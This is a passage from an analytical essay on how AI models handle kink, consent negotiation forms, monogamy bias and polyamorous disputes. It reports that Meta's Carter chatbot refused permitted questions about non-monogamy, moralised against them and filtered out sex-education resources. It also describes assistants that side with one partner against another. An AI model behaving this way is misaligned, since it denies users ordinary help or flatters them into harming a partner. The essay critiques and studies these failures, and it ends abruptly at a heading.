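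In the invented example, the detector would miss 10 of the 50 victims and wrongly flag 190 other people. This reply gives all 50 a way to recognise the problem and somewhere to go, including those who close the chat without answering the question. The other 950 people have to read a few extra sentences, without being accused of anything. The reply also names a specific danger, as a risk-based warning should. The same warning would be out of place in an answer about tying a wrist, where the user hasn't described any continuing control.

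Outside help can be worth suggesting. In the 2014 survey by Wright and colleagues, 144 people had used victim services after a violation, and 90% said the providers were helpful. They had chosen to go, so others might have had a worse experience. Only 29 people had gone to the police. Dunkley and Brotto describe interviews with 20 members of Israel's BDSM community, who were deterred from going to the police by fears of being blamed, stigmatized or exposed as kinky. An assistant can make it easier to ask for help by suggesting words that leave the kink out, such as "My husband keeps my bank card and I'm afraid to say no to him."

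Even when the assistant withholds a verdict on the relationship, it should be clear about particular acts. If Beth says her husband kept caning her after she used her safeword, the assistant should tell her plainly that he no longer had her consent. If she says he strangled her against her will or has threatened to kill her, it should tell her she may be in serious danger and help her reach emergency or specialist support before asking anything else about the rules.

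No published trial seems to have compared this approach with flagging. Its main weakness is that someone who badly needs to hear the word "abuse" may too easily dismiss a question. If the answers keep suggesting abuse, as Beth's do, the assistant should say that what she describes sounds like coercive control and explain which details suggest this.

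## Drafting negotiations, limits lists and check-ins

Partners can negotiate a scene by talking, but some want something in writing. An assistant can produce a convincing consent form in seconds, though whether it helps depends on what it covers and who fills it in.

### What people ask for

People ask for several kinds of document, and one request may combine a few of them:

- A yes/no/maybe list names activities, and each partner marks every one. It works best if they fill in separate copies before comparing, so that neither adjusts an answer to please the other.
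- A limits list records what a person won't do. A hard limit is a flat no, while a soft limit allows something under certain conditions, such as a blindfold but only with a familiar partner.
- A health disclosure covers conditions, medicines and old injuries that affect what is safe.
- A stop plan sets a safeword, often "red" to stop and "yellow" to slow down, and a signal for someone who can't speak.
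- A check-in script gives the top short questions to ask during the scene.
- An aftercare plan says what each person wants afterwards.
- A relationship contract sets out rules for continuing dominance and submission.

The NCSF's *Consent Negotiation* (2019) tells people to agree on protection against pregnancy and infection, to say whether a partner may touch their genitals or breasts, and to make sure a trusted friend knows where they will be. A generic list could easily miss these items.

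Relationship contracts aren't legally binding, and partners still need to consent to what happens later. *Consenting to Change* (DeLaney, 2023) describes *State v. Van*, a 2004 Nebraska case in which the partners had negotiated a "no-limits" relationship. The court found that the agreement didn't amount to consent because the defendant had ignored the other person's withdrawal. A contract can still be a useful record of what two people want from each other. But if a user asks for a clause under which the submissive can never leave or refuse, the assistant should say that it has no legal force and offer one that lets either partner end the arrangement. A controlling partner could use a clause like the one requested to frighten someone into staying.

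### The five steps of Explicit Prior Permission

Explicit Prior Permission (EPP) makes a good checklist for these documents because it is short and rules out some common bad drafting. The NCSF's *Law Enforcement Brochure* (2024) gives five steps, shown here with invented wording:

| Step | Wording that helps | Wording that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the acts and their intensity | "Up to 20 slaps on the buttocks, not hard enough to bruise" | "Impact play" |
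| Agree which resistance is role-play | "I may shout 'no' and struggle. Carry on unless I say 'red'" | "Resistance may occur" |
| Keep a way to stop at any time | "I'll drop the keys if I'm gagged" | "I'll say 'red'", for someone wearing a gag |
| Be of sound mind | "We'll postpone if either of us has been drinking" | "Both parties are competent adults" |
| Don't risk serious injury | "No rope on the neck, and no suspension" | "He accepts all risks" |

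The last step makes EPP stricter than RACK, which lets people accept a serious danger once they understand it. The brochure's examples of serious injury are a disfiguring permanent mark, impairment of a limb or organ, and a risk of death. Strangulation therefore fails EPP even if both partners agree to it. The husband who accepts that a bullwhip may scar him satisfies RACK but perhaps not EPP.

### The link to the American Law Institute

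The NCSF says that EPP is part of the American Law Institute's revised model law on sexual assault, and the institute's text confirms this. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws for states to adopt. The NCSF's *Consent Counts!* (2021) announced that the institute had approved the revision that June, and NYU Law's *American Law Institute members approve Model Penal Code on sexual assault* also reports the vote. Murphy (2023), one of the revision's two drafters, says in *Article 213 of the American Law Institute’s Model Penal Code* that the institute finalised it in 2022, after ten years of controversial debate.

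Section 213.10 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (2022), a draft for that year's annual meeting, sets out a defence for an accused person who reasonably believed that the partner had personally given explicit permission, aloud or in writing. The partner must have said that the accused may ignore expressions of unwillingness, identified the force or restraint allowed, and named the words or gestures that withdraw permission. The defence fails if the accused recklessly ignored the risk that the partner had withdrawn permission or was under 18. It also fails if the partner would be unconscious or otherwise unable to withdraw permission.

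It is harder to establish how much the NCSF shaped this text. The group says it took part for more than six years and that the institute's report recognises its contributions. The NCSF's legal counsel, Dick Cunningham, was a member of the institute. DeLaney cites another member, George Liebmann, who moved unsuccessfully to strike the section, arguing that it went against existing case law and a consensus in society.

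The NCSF overstates the effect when it says the revision "decriminalizes" BDSM. A model law doesn't change a state's law until the state adopts it, and the NCSF's *Creating Assault & Sexual Assault Policies that Protect All Virginia Citizens* (2026) was still urging Virginia to do so in June 2026. In states that haven't adopted the section, lawyers can cite it, but judges don't have to follow it. The defence also applies only to the model code's sexual offences, so it might not help someone charged with ordinary assault over a caning that involved no sexual contact. In 2021 the NCSF said no American appellate court had accepted consent as a defence to an assault or abuse charge arising from BDSM. An assistant should therefore never tell a couple that a completed EPP form will protect them from prosecution.

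### Believing in the conversation and having it

The NCSF says EPP describes how BDSM communities already practise consent. *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample* gives this some support. Its 388 participants were 116 members of the BDSM community, 114 people from other minorities (such as LGBTIQ+ people and swingers) and 158 from the majority. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and described the last time they had sex with a new partner.

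| Measure | BDSM | Other minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in my circles would ask first, conventional acts | 4.60 | 4.47 | 4.36 |
| People in my circles would ask first, BDSM acts | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.35 |
| People in my circles think one should ask, conventional acts | 4.86 | 4.78 | 4.87 |
| People in my circles think one should ask, BDSM acts | 5.99 | 5.84 | 5.93 |
| Talking about consent is disruptive | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.79 |
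| Described asking for consent with last new partner | 40% | 29% | 25% |

BDSM participants felt only slightly more strongly than the majority that asking for consent is common in their circles, and the three groups barely differed on whether people should ask. The larger differences in the last row were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for political views or number of partners. The researchers also left the word "consent" out of their instructions to avoid prompting anyone, so some participants may have asked for it without mentioning it.

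Across all three groups, only 31% described asking. If people mostly agree that they should discuss consent but often don't, another explanation of its importance won't help them much. Suggested questions may help more, and an assistant can easily write them.

In 2024, Marcantonio, Avery and colleagues published an early evaluation of how Snapchat's My AI answered questions about consent, refusals, sexual assault and sexting. They found its answers generally consistent, but the variations suggested that young people still needed educators as well. The study is now mainly of historical interest because, according to *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, My AI ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also leaves open whether a chatbot can draft a negotiation well, because a negotiation, unlike a general definition of consent, depends on facts that only the partners know.

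### A draft for Maya and Tom

Suppose Maya writes, "Tom wants me to tie him up and gag him on Saturday. Can you write us a consent form?" A poor answer would be a page of legal-sounding text in which "the parties" agree to "restraint and related activities". It would look complete but wouldn't tell Maya how Tom can stop her while he is gagged.

The assistant should ask what they have in mind besides the rope and gag, whether that includes sex, and whether Tom will fill in his own answers. It should also tell Maya to ask him whether he can breathe easily through his nose and has any condition or injury that matters. It doesn't have to wait for replies before drafting. If it leaves blanks, the couple can complete them on paper, which also keeps Tom's medical details out of the chat. The draft might read:

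1. On Saturday, Maya may tie Tom's wrists in front of him while he lies on his side on the bed, for up to ___ minutes. She may gag him with ___, which must leave his nose clear and be impossible to swallow.
2. Tom also says yes to ___, maybe to ___ and no to ___. Maya says yes to ___, maybe to ___ and no to ___.
3. Sexual touching we both want: ___. Protection we'll use: ___.
4. Tom may pretend to protest: yes / no. If we haven't circled "yes", any protest stops the scene.
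5. Tom will hold a bunch of keys and drop it to stop. Three loud hums mean the same. Maya will take the gag out first and then untie him. Maya can stop by saying "red".
6. Every ___ minutes, Maya will squeeze Tom's hand twice, and he'll squeeze back twice. If he doesn't, she'll stop.
7. Health conditions, medicines and injuries we need to know about: Tom ___, Maya ___. What to do if one causes trouble: ___.
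8. We won't drink or take recreational drugs beforehand. If either of us has, we'll postpone.
9. Maya will stay in the room and keep safety scissors within reach.
10. Afterwards, Tom would like ___ and Maya would like ___. We'll talk about how it went on Sunday.
11. Either of us can change or cancel any of this at any time. A blank means no.

The assistant has written the parts that would suit almost any couple trying this and left the partners to fill in their own wishes and health details. It shouldn't add "Tom has no medical conditions" to make the form look finished, because Maya could easily think Tom had said so. A blank under health needs an answer before they start, since "no" there could mean that Tom is well or that he hasn't thought about it.

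Leaving health out of a negotiation could be dangerous. A man with a blocked nose may be unable to breathe properly when gagged, and someone who has dislocated a shoulder may need a different tie. The assistant should also suggest skipping the gag the first time, because it can obstruct breathing and takes away the easiest way to report a problem.

The clause on alcohol has to apply on Saturday as well as on the day Tom fills in the form. Under the model code, his permission isn't valid if he was too drunk to judge what he was doing when he gave it. Maya also loses the defence if she relies on permission that he will be unable to withdraw, so a form he signed sober on Thursday wouldn't cover him on Saturday if he were too drunk to signal. Maya needs to be sober too, or she may miss the signal.

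A spoken safeword doesn't work for someone wearing a gag. The keys solve most of that problem, but a compressed nerve could make Tom's hand harder to control, so he needs the hums as a backup. The hand squeeze is for when he can't signal at all. Without it, Maya might mistake his silence for enjoyment when he has fainted.

### Can a well-written form make consent worse?

A form can do harm if it replaces the conversation. Suppose Tom goes stiff and quiet after ten minutes. Without a form, Maya might ask whether he was all right. If he has signed an agreement to 30 minutes, she may feel entitled to carry on, and he may feel that he has no right to stop. The NCSF leaflet tells tops to ask if they aren't sure whether a partner wants to stop, and this advice applies even when the partner has signed a form.

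Fluent writing can also hide a disagreement. If Maya wants a firm spanking and Tom wants a light one, an assistant that combines their notes might write "moderate". They can both agree to that word while imagining different things. An awkward draft that lists "Maya: firm. Tom: light" is more useful because they can see what they still have to settle.

The risk is greater when one partner drafts for both. The assistant has only Maya's account of what Tom wants, and it can turn her guess into a confident statement under his name. Tom then has to dispute a finished text, clause by clause, with someone he wants to please. Assistants also tend to side with the user, so one could help a dominant make a contract steadily stricter without asking what the submissive thinks. Monash Lens' *From deepfakes to chatbots* (2025) warns that AI could obscure the need for communication and consent, but it is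 a commentary about young people, not a study of negotiation documents.

Printed checklists can also replace conversation, and kink communities have used written guides without AI. But partners have to fill in a blank checklist themselves, while an assistant can fill in plausible answers under their names. The model code requires a person to give permission "personally", which is a good rule for drafting even where it isn't law.

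The best argument for written drafts is that they make difficult subjects easier to raise. Some people find it easier to tick "no" beside an activity than to refuse it aloud, and a list may remind them to mention epilepsy or contraception. The consent-norms survey only modestly supports the idea that embarrassment is the obstacle, since participants in all three groups tended to disagree that talking about consent was disruptive. But they had volunteered for a study of sexual attitudes, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the subject. Neither that survey nor the My AI study tested whether a form changes what partners do.

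On balance, an assistant should help with these documents but write them mainly as questions. It can suggest separate copies, limit the agreement to one evening and leave out signature lines, which do little except make the agreement seem final. Tenebris, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Kink Communities*, likewise has AI propose clauses and lets either partner veto them. Partners also need to keep talking after they finish the form. Heather, who works with the NCSF, told KQED that people should talk before, during and after sex, and that it is fine to raise something the next day or a week later.

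If Maya asks the assistant to fill in Tom's answers because he is busy, it should leave them blank and give her questions to ask him. If he has no time to answer them before Saturday, they can postpone the scene.

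## The assumption of monogamy in relationship advice

Most people assume that a relationship will be exclusive, so few couples negotiate it. An assistant that gives relationship advice may make the same assumption. The assumption will usually be right, but advice based on it can be useless or insulting to people who have agreed on something else.

### Mononormativity, monogamism and couple-centric bias

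The psychotherapist Y. Gávriel Ansara (2023), in *Getting real about monogamism*, defines three related terms:

- Mononormativity, which Ansara takes from Pieper and Bauer (2005), is a social standard that sorts relationships into monogamy and "infidelity". An agreed second relationship is neither, so people tend to see it as cheating.
- Monogamism is the belief that monogamous people and relationships are superior, more mature or more natural.
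- Couple-centric bias is the assumption that everyone has, or should want, a relationship of two.

Someone can follow the standard without holding the belief. A clinic's intake form may have room for only one partner because nobody thought about it, not because anyone disapproves of polyamory. In an earlier article, *Challenging everyday monogamism*, Ansara (2020) used "monogamism" more broadly, to mean a system of oppression. The narrower meaning is easier to test because one can check whether an answer ranks monogamy above the alternatives.

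Ansara also reproduces Kean's list of 11 mononormative ideas. Two of them contradict each other: that having sex with someone means you are serious about them, and that having sex with several people means you aren't serious about any of them. Another is that "faithful" means "monogamous". If a wife has a boyfriend and keeps every promise she made to her husband, neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful" describes her well. An assistant can avoid the problem by asking whether she broke an agreement.

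The same assumption appears in research. Moors and colleagues point out that well-known theories of intimacy, including attachment theory, implicitly treat monogamy as the best arrangement. A model trained on such writing could easily have picked up the assumption, although nobody seems to have traced this.

### Assuming, blaming and advising against

An assistant can favour monogamy in three ways, and each needs a different justification:

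| What the assistant does | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes monogamy when the user hasn't said | "My partner has a date on Friday and I'm upset" gets advice on surviving an affair | Most couples are monogamous |
| Blames non-monogamy for whatever is wrong | A polyamorous man who argues with his wife about housework hears that he should close the relationship | A reason to think the two are connected |
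| Advises against non-monogamy | A couple ask how to open their marriage and the assistant tells them not to | Good evidence that it harms most couples who try it |

An assistant that assumes a couple is monogamous is guessing, and it can make the guess harmless by stating it: "If you two are exclusive, this sounds like a breach of trust. If you've agreed to see other people, what about this date bothers you?" The addition is short, and it also helps a user who isn't sure what the couple agreed to.

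Blaming non-monogamy is harder to spot because it can look like insight. One check is to reverse the case. An assistant would not tell a monogamous man who argues with his partner about housework that he needs a second partner, so it should give a polyamorous man with the same problem advice about housework too. But if he says they argue because he is at his girlfriend's whenever it is his turn to clean, the assistant should discuss the arrangement.

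### The same bias among therapists

Assistants often refer users to a therapist, who may have the same bias. According to Ansara, many relationship therapists learned that polyamory results from poor impulse control, insecure attachment or immaturity. Ansara also cites Kisler and Lock, who say that virtually all the assessments therapists use were designed for married heterosexual couples and tested only on them. After Ansara gave a talk on polyamorous families to a national family therapy body, one therapist objected that the talk was "not about families".

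Ansara is a polyamorous therapist who campaigns on this issue, and an anecdote can't show how common the bias is. Ansara's clients often preferred polyamorous therapists to monogamous ones, but these clients had chosen to see one. Still, a referral is less helpful if the therapist treats non-monogamy as the illness. If an assistant has a real reason to suggest therapy, it can advise the user to ask beforehand whether the therapist has worked with non-monogamous clients.

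Ansara usefully distinguishes people who are unhappy with their partner from people who are unhappy with monogamy. A therapist who hears about an affair and looks only for faults in the marriage could miss the difference. But Ansara goes too far in describing "non-consensual or compulsory monogamy" as a coercive control dynamic, and in advising therapists to investigate whether a couple explicitly agreed to be exclusive. If each spouse knew the other expected fidelity, they had an agreement, even if they never said it aloud. A woman who has just discovered her husband's affair would have good reason to be angry if an assistant began by asking whether he had ever really promised.

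### Meta's dating coach

The best-documented case of an assistant advising against non-monogamy is Carter, a "practical dating coach" chatbot that Meta launched in 2023 on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. In Gizmodo's *Meta's New AI Dating Coach Will Kink Shame You* (2023), a reporter asked Carter how to find a girlfriend interested in swinging. Carter replied that this wasn't a good idea and that it was there to help with healthy relationships, not "potential harmful activities".

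Carter gave similar answers about other arrangements. OPEN, an advocacy group for non-monogamous people, reports on its campaign page *Fix Meta's biased AI chatbot* that when a user said he and his partner wanted to explore an open relationship, Carter advised against it and warned of jealousy and insecurity. Powell's *Tell Mark* quotes Carter's reply to a couple curious about polyamory. After similar warnings, Carter added, "Monogamy fosters deeper connection, loyalty, and longterm stability."

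The Gizmodo reporter also asked how to learn about kinks and fetishes. Carter suggested books, articles and "respectful communities", and when he asked for titles, it listed *The Ethical Slut*, *BDSM 101* and *The New Bottoming Book*. A second later, the list was replaced by a message that called the request a big red flag and offered to talk about "relationship green flags" instead. When he asked for websites about sex education, Carter again gave a list and then deleted the addresses. It looks like a filter on the model's output removed the titles and addresses.

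A Meta spokesperson, Kevin McAlister, replied with a passage from the company's launch announcement, which said Meta was training its models on safety guidelines to make them less likely to give answers that were "potentially harmful or inappropriate for all ages". Brad Jones, the founder of a dating app for kinky people, had spotted the problem. He told Gizmodo that Meta's approach could itself harm young users, who might hear that their ordinary desires were dangerous. Jones had a competing product to promote, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

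Meta's explanation accounts for some of this behaviour. A company with teenage users might well delete links to sex education along with a reading list on bondage. But concern about age would lead a chatbot to decline the question about polyamory, not to claim that monogamy creates more loyalty. A rule against sexual content doesn't explain that claim either, because the couple hadn't asked about sex. The reporter found Carter's answers about LGBTQ+ people inclusive, and Carter readily sent him to a website of celebrities' feet when he asked about foot fetishism. Its answers therefore treated some sex outside Rubin's charmed circle as respectable, but still excluded having a second partner.

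OPEN published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and invited the public to sign it. The letter objected that Carter portrayed non-monogamous relationships as riskier, less committed and damaging to trust. It asked Meta to apologise publicly, correct the answers immediately, and talk to non-monogamous, sex-positive and kink communities. According to OPEN, Meta then quietly changed the chatbot, after which it refused to discuss non-monogamy but still recommended monogamy. OPEN attributes the change to the outcry, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to verify.

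The new refusals removed a dubious claim about open relationships but didn't replace it with anything useful. A couple who had already decided to go ahead could still learn nothing from Carter about condoms, testing or what to agree on beforehand.

### What newer studies can tell us

Carter is now mainly of historical interest, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether the assistants of 2025 and 2026 give similar advice. Such a test could compare the answers to two questions: "My husband spends three evenings a week at band practice. How do I ask for more time with him?" and "My husband spends three evenings a week with his girlfriend, as we agreed. How do I ask for more time with him?" Both wives want the same thing, so if the assistant often suggests that the second reconsider her marriage but never tells the first that her husband should give up music, it is probably blaming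 the non-monogamous arrangement.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) suggests another explanation for vague or cautious answers. It compared models' advice with the top comments on a Reddit relationship forum, using a "leave ratio" to measure how far the advice favoured leaving a partner. On posts where the forum largely agreed, the top comments had a ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for Gemini, 0.56 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.34 for Ministral. The models' answers tended to identify the same concerns as the comments and express sympathy, but avoided telling people what to do.

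Reddit users aren't necessarily right, since they like dramatic advice and may tell too many people to leave. But if models hedge on relationships generally, a vague answer about an open marriage is poor evidence of bias against non-monogamy. General caution wouldn't explain a firm recommendation to stay monogamous, though, because these models seem to avoid giving such firm advice.

### Are monogamous people more satisfied?

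Researchers can check, at least roughly, Carter's claim about deeper connection. *Countering the Monogamy-Superiority Myth* (Anderson, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) combined studies with 24,489 participants in total. It expressed each difference between monogamous and non-monogamous people as Hedges' g, the gap between the two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. A positive value means non-monogamous people were more satisfied, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate.

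| Comparison with monogamous people | Studies | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship satisfaction, all types | 29 | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.10 |
| Sexual satisfaction, all types | 17 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Trust | 5 | 0.12 | 0.001 to 0.24 |
| Sexual satisfaction, polyamorous people | 6 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Sexual satisfaction, swingers | 2 | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| Relationship satisfaction, Canadian national sample | 1 | −0.33 | −0.63 to −0.04 |
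| Relationship satisfaction, US national sample | 1 | −0.28 | −0.49 to −0.06 |

On average, the two groups were about equally satisfied with their relationships and sex lives. The result for trust was only just statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that monogamy produces more trust. A German survey of 1,623 people by Morar-Bolba, Banse and Conley (2025), in *Consensual Non-Monogamy (CNM)*, had similar results. Relationship satisfaction differed by relationship type only among lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer participants, among whom monogamous people were slightly less satisfied than polyamorous people.

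The last two rows of the table are the main reason for doubt. Most participants in the meta-analysis came from social networks and from surveys passed from person to person. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such studies may have had better experiences than others, and that members of a stigmatised group may want to justify their choices. Only two of the studies used nationally representative samples, and monogamous participants were more satisfied in both. These samples included only about 50 non-monogamous people in Canada and 80 in the United States, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But "myth" is too strong a word when the two best samples both found a difference in the same direction.

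A difference of 0.3 would still be a weak basis for advising a particular couple. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen monogamous person would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen non-monogamous one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The studies' results also vary far more than chance would predict. For relationship satisfaction, 93.8% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies (a measure known as I²). In the results table, 17 comparisons showed no significant difference, seven favoured monogamy and five favoured non-monogamy, though the article's text gives six for each side. An average close to zero therefore doesn't mean that being monogamous or non-monogamous makes no difference to anyone.

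The most extreme result, a g of −1.67, seems to come from *Intimate Dynamics and Relationship Satisfaction among LGB Adolescents*. Its monogamous participants scored 8.41 for satisfaction and its non-monogamous ones 6.33. Judging by the published statistics, only about three of the 42 people in that comparison were non-monogamous, but the meta-analysis weighted the study as if there had been about 44 non-monogamous participants. Without this study, the overall average would be roughly zero, so the apparent mistake makes non-monogamy look slightly worse than it should.

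None of these comparisons accounts for people whose arrangements failed. Participants had to have a partner, so a couple who opened their marriage and divorced a year later would be missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 couples open their marriages, 40 split up because of it, and the other 60 are as happy as the average monogamous couple. A survey of those 60 would find no difference in happiness, but it would miss the risk of breaking up, which is most of what the couples wanted to know. Monogamous samples also leave out divorced couples, so the omission matters only if one group breaks up more often. To find out, researchers would have to follow couples from before they opened their relationships.

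An assistant could honestly tell a couple that people in open relationships report about the same satisfaction as others, though the best samples somewhat favour monogamy, and that nobody knows how often opening a marriage ends it. It couldn't honestly repeat what Carter said.

### Critics who expect harm to women

Some critics might accept that most of today's volunteers are happy and still expect harm if non-monogamy spreads, especially to women. Their argument goes roughly like this:

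1. Many women depend on a partner for money or housing, particularly while they are raising small children.
2. The expectation of monogamy lets a woman refuse an open marriage without having to defend herself.
3. If open marriages become normal, refusing will seem unreasonable, and some women will agree to what they don't want.

Satisfaction surveys can't refute this prediction, because it is about people who haven't yet opened their marriages. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also didn't report results for men and women separately, though Anderson and colleagues mention one that found no significant difference between them.

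The second premise is the weak point, because the same expectation can also make it harder for a woman to say that she wants something other than monogamy, if monogamy is the only respectable choice. It is difficult to know which effect is larger. A related worry is that a few sought-after men would have many partners while other men had none. This worry is based mainly on societies where only men may have several spouses, so it applies only loosely to arrangements where women may also have several partners.

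Even if the critics are right about society, their argument doesn't justify advising every couple against non-monogamy. An assistant wouldn't tell a couple to have a baby because the birth rate is falling. The harm the critics describe comes from partners agreeing unwillingly, so the sensible response is to check that both are willing.

### Opening a marriage to save it

Suppose a man writes, "My wife and I have been fighting for a year and we've stopped having sex. We both think opening the marriage might save it. Where do we start?"

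There seems to be no study that follows couples in this position, and the satisfaction surveys mostly describe people already in non-monogamous relationships. There is still good reason for caution, because an open marriage gives a couple more to agree on, such as nights away, safer sex and how much to tell each other, and these two already find it hard to agree. People used to monogamy may also find non-monogamy more painful than they expect. Ansara describes a study by Mogilski and colleagues in which 529 monogamous people were more distressed than 159 non-monogamous people when they imagined their partner with someone else. Experience may reduce jealousy, or less jealous people may choose non-monogamy. Either way, a warning about jealousy makes more sense for this couple than for people who have been polyamorous for ten years.

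The assistant might answer:

"I'd be careful about opening the marriage to fix it, because you'd have a lot more to agree on while you're already fighting. What are the fights about? If the main problem is that one of you wants much more sex than the other, seeing other people might help with that. If one of you has stopped trusting the other, it probably won't, and I'd work on that before involving other people, who could get hurt too. If you both still want to try it, I'd talk first about condoms and testing, what each of you wants to know, and what happens if one of you wants to stop."

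This is a risk-based hedge, since each part concerns something the man described or can do. It also passes the test of equal treatment if the assistant would be similarly wary of a couple who wanted a baby to save their marriage. Opening a marriage and having a baby can both be fine ideas for a happy couple, but they can be bad ways to fix an unhappy marriage, and both involve another person who didn't cause the trouble.

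### Pressing a spouse to agree

The problem is much easier to see when one partner wants to open the marriage and tries to wear the other down. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) created a benchmark that includes a question about how a character can pressure a spouse to agree to an open marriage. The question is an example from a category of 100 about consent and autonomy, which the researchers put to five models in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, graded all the answers, including its own. An answer got 1 if it helped in detail without any warning, 3 if it acknowledged the harm but gave some help, and 5 if it refused.

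GPT-5 averaged 3.56 for the category, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.12, Llama 4 Scout 1.99, Qwen3 1.81 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.39. The lowest scores mean the model usually gave the help requested. Basu and colleagues don't report separate results for the open marriage question, and developers have released newer models since.

The category also includes questions about how a character could get an elderly parent to change a will, and requests for a script to pressure someone into signing a contract. All of these involve pressure, and the question would be just as objectionable if the character wanted a third child. A developer who trained a model on examples like these should therefore add honest questions about open marriages, because the model might otherwise learn to refuse the subject instead of the coercion. The scoring also treats every refusal as ideal, although a novelist may need to write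 a manipulative husband convincingly.

Real users rarely describe what they want help with as "pressure". A husband is more likely to write, "My wife keeps saying no to an open marriage. How do I get her to see that it would be good for us?" An assistant that tends to agree with its user may give him arguments to use on her. *Sweet Talkers* warns that a model giving romantic advice can affirm a user's premises without questioning them. Some people surveyed by Hobbs and colleagues had noticed this, and one called chatbots "too pro-me".

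One partner can also use the assistant's answers against the other. Willison (2025) quotes a Futurism article about a woman who questioned ChatGPT aloud while driving, with her wife and their young children in the car. Her leading questions produced answers that berated her wife, who had recently asked for a separation. The couple weren't arguing about non-monogamy, but a husband could easily use a list of the benefits of open marriage against his wife in the same way.

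The assistant should tell the husband that his wife has answered. He can say once, honestly, how much this matters to him and ask what worries her, but he shouldn't keep asking until she gives in. Apart from the moral reason, he might not enjoy an open marriage he got that way. *Romantic relationship configurations and their correlates among LGBTQ+ persons* cites a study in which non-monogamous relationships with less mutual consent and comfort had the worst individual and relationship outcomes.

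Ultimatums are harder to judge. In the NCSF's 2012 survey, nearly all practitioners said that consent obtained by threatening to end the relationship is invalid. But people are free to leave a marriage, and a husband who has decided that he can't stay monogamous would be deceiving his wife if he hid it. He can tell her and leave if he must, but he shouldn't treat a "yes" that she gives only to keep him, or to keep her home, as a sign that she wants an open marriage.

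Suppose a couple agreed on polyamory years ago, and the husband now asks an AI assistant, "How do I make my wife give up her boyfriend?" He may have good reasons for wanting to be exclusive, and the assistant can help him explain them. But it shouldn't help him pressure her into exclusivity if it would refuse to help a man pressure his wife into an open marriage.

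## Disputes among polyamorous people over veto, hierarchy and couple privilege

Polyamorous people disagree about how much say one partner should have over another partner's relationships. An assistant that isn't biased against polyamory can still take a side in this dispute.

Suppose Claire and Marcus have been married for ten years and have two children and a mortgage. When they opened the marriage, they agreed that either could end the other's outside relationships. Marcus has been seeing Nina for 18 months, but he did not tell her about the agreement for the first six. Claire now wants him to end the relationship because he has been spending evenings with Nina when he was supposed to be looking after the children.

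### What the words mean

Claire is Marcus's primary partner and Nina is a secondary partner. *Perceptions of primary and secondary relationships in polyamory* (Balzarini, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) describes primary partners as people who typically share a home and money, and may be married or raising children together. Secondary partners usually live apart and get less time and priority. Some people dislike the term "secondary". *Polyamory does not equal hierarchy* (Solopoly, 2014) prefers "non-primary" and quotes a friend of the writer as saying that there are no secondary people.

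A hierarchy is descriptive if it only reflects how things are. Marcus might give Claire more of his time because they have children to bring up. It is prescriptive if rules keep it that way, such as a rule that he can never go on holiday with Nina. A veto is a rule that lets one partner unilaterally end another's outside relationship, and *Is Hierarchy Bad?* calls it the most common way hierarchy shows up.

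Couple privilege means the advantages society gives an established couple. For example, Marcus's mother invites Claire for Christmas, and a hospital would phone Claire if he were hurt. The newsletter Decolonizing Love distinguishes having these advantages, which Claire didn't create, from choosing to use them as power over Nina's relationship.

Relationship anarchy rejects standard rules about what each kind of relationship must include. The name comes from a Swedish pamphlet by Andie Nordgren, whose English version is *The short instructional manifesto for relationship anarchy* (Nordgren, 2006). Its headings include "Love and respect instead of entitlement" and "Customize your commitments". Nordgren accepts commitments that people design for themselves, and a Portuguese translation of the manifesto says that raising children or living together needn't depend on romantic feelings. On this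 view, Marcus could owe Claire his share of the childcare without owing her a say over whom he loves. The philosophers Moen and Sørlie argue that relationship anarchy is compatible with only some forms of polyamory, and a marriage with a veto is probably not one of them.

### The case against a veto

The best-known attack on vetoes is *More Than Two* (2014), a guide to polyamory by Franklin Veaux and Eve Rickert. According to Xtra Magazine's *More Than Two challenges accepted polyamory pacts*, they counted hierarchical relationships, "primary" partners, vetoes and non-negotiable rules among the bad ways to be non-monogamous, even when a couple agrees on them. The book's list of rights, reprinted as *The Relationship Bill of Rights from More Than Two* (Rickert, 2014), gives people an equal say in deciding what form their relationships take.

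Rickert set out the argument more fully in *Can polyamorous hierarchies be ethical?* (2016), on her blog Brighter Than Sunflowers. She defines a hierarchy as an arrangement in which someone has more power over a partner's other relationship than the people in that relationship do. Claire and Marcus might reply that they negotiated their veto fairly, but Rickert argues that the person it affects most was missing from the negotiation and usually gets the rules on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

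It isn't obvious that this wrongs Nina, since Marcus could leave her for any reason and nobody thinks she has a right to keep him. But under a veto, he has promised to leave her if his spouse asks, whatever he then thinks of the relationship. Nothing Nina says or does can affect his decision, which is what critics mean when they say that a veto treats the third person as disposable. A defender could reply that other promises to a spouse work the same way. A man who has promised not to move abroad has to turn down a job there, however good it is. Unlike turning down a job, though, leaving Nina hurts someone who has loved Marcus for 18 months.

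Critics of vetoes can still accept some ultimatums as boundaries. In Brighter Than Sunflowers, Rickert discusses a memoir in which Elena tells her boyfriend Gilles to choose between her and his wife, Louisa. Rickert treats this as a legitimate boundary if Elena is prepared to hear "no" and leave, but as a veto if she feels entitled to a "yes" and would punish a refusal with anger or guilt. The words of the ultimatum may be identical, and Louisa may lose her husband either way. An assistant told only "my wife says it's her or me" can't tell whether the wife is setting a boundary or using a veto.

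### What became of *More Than Two*

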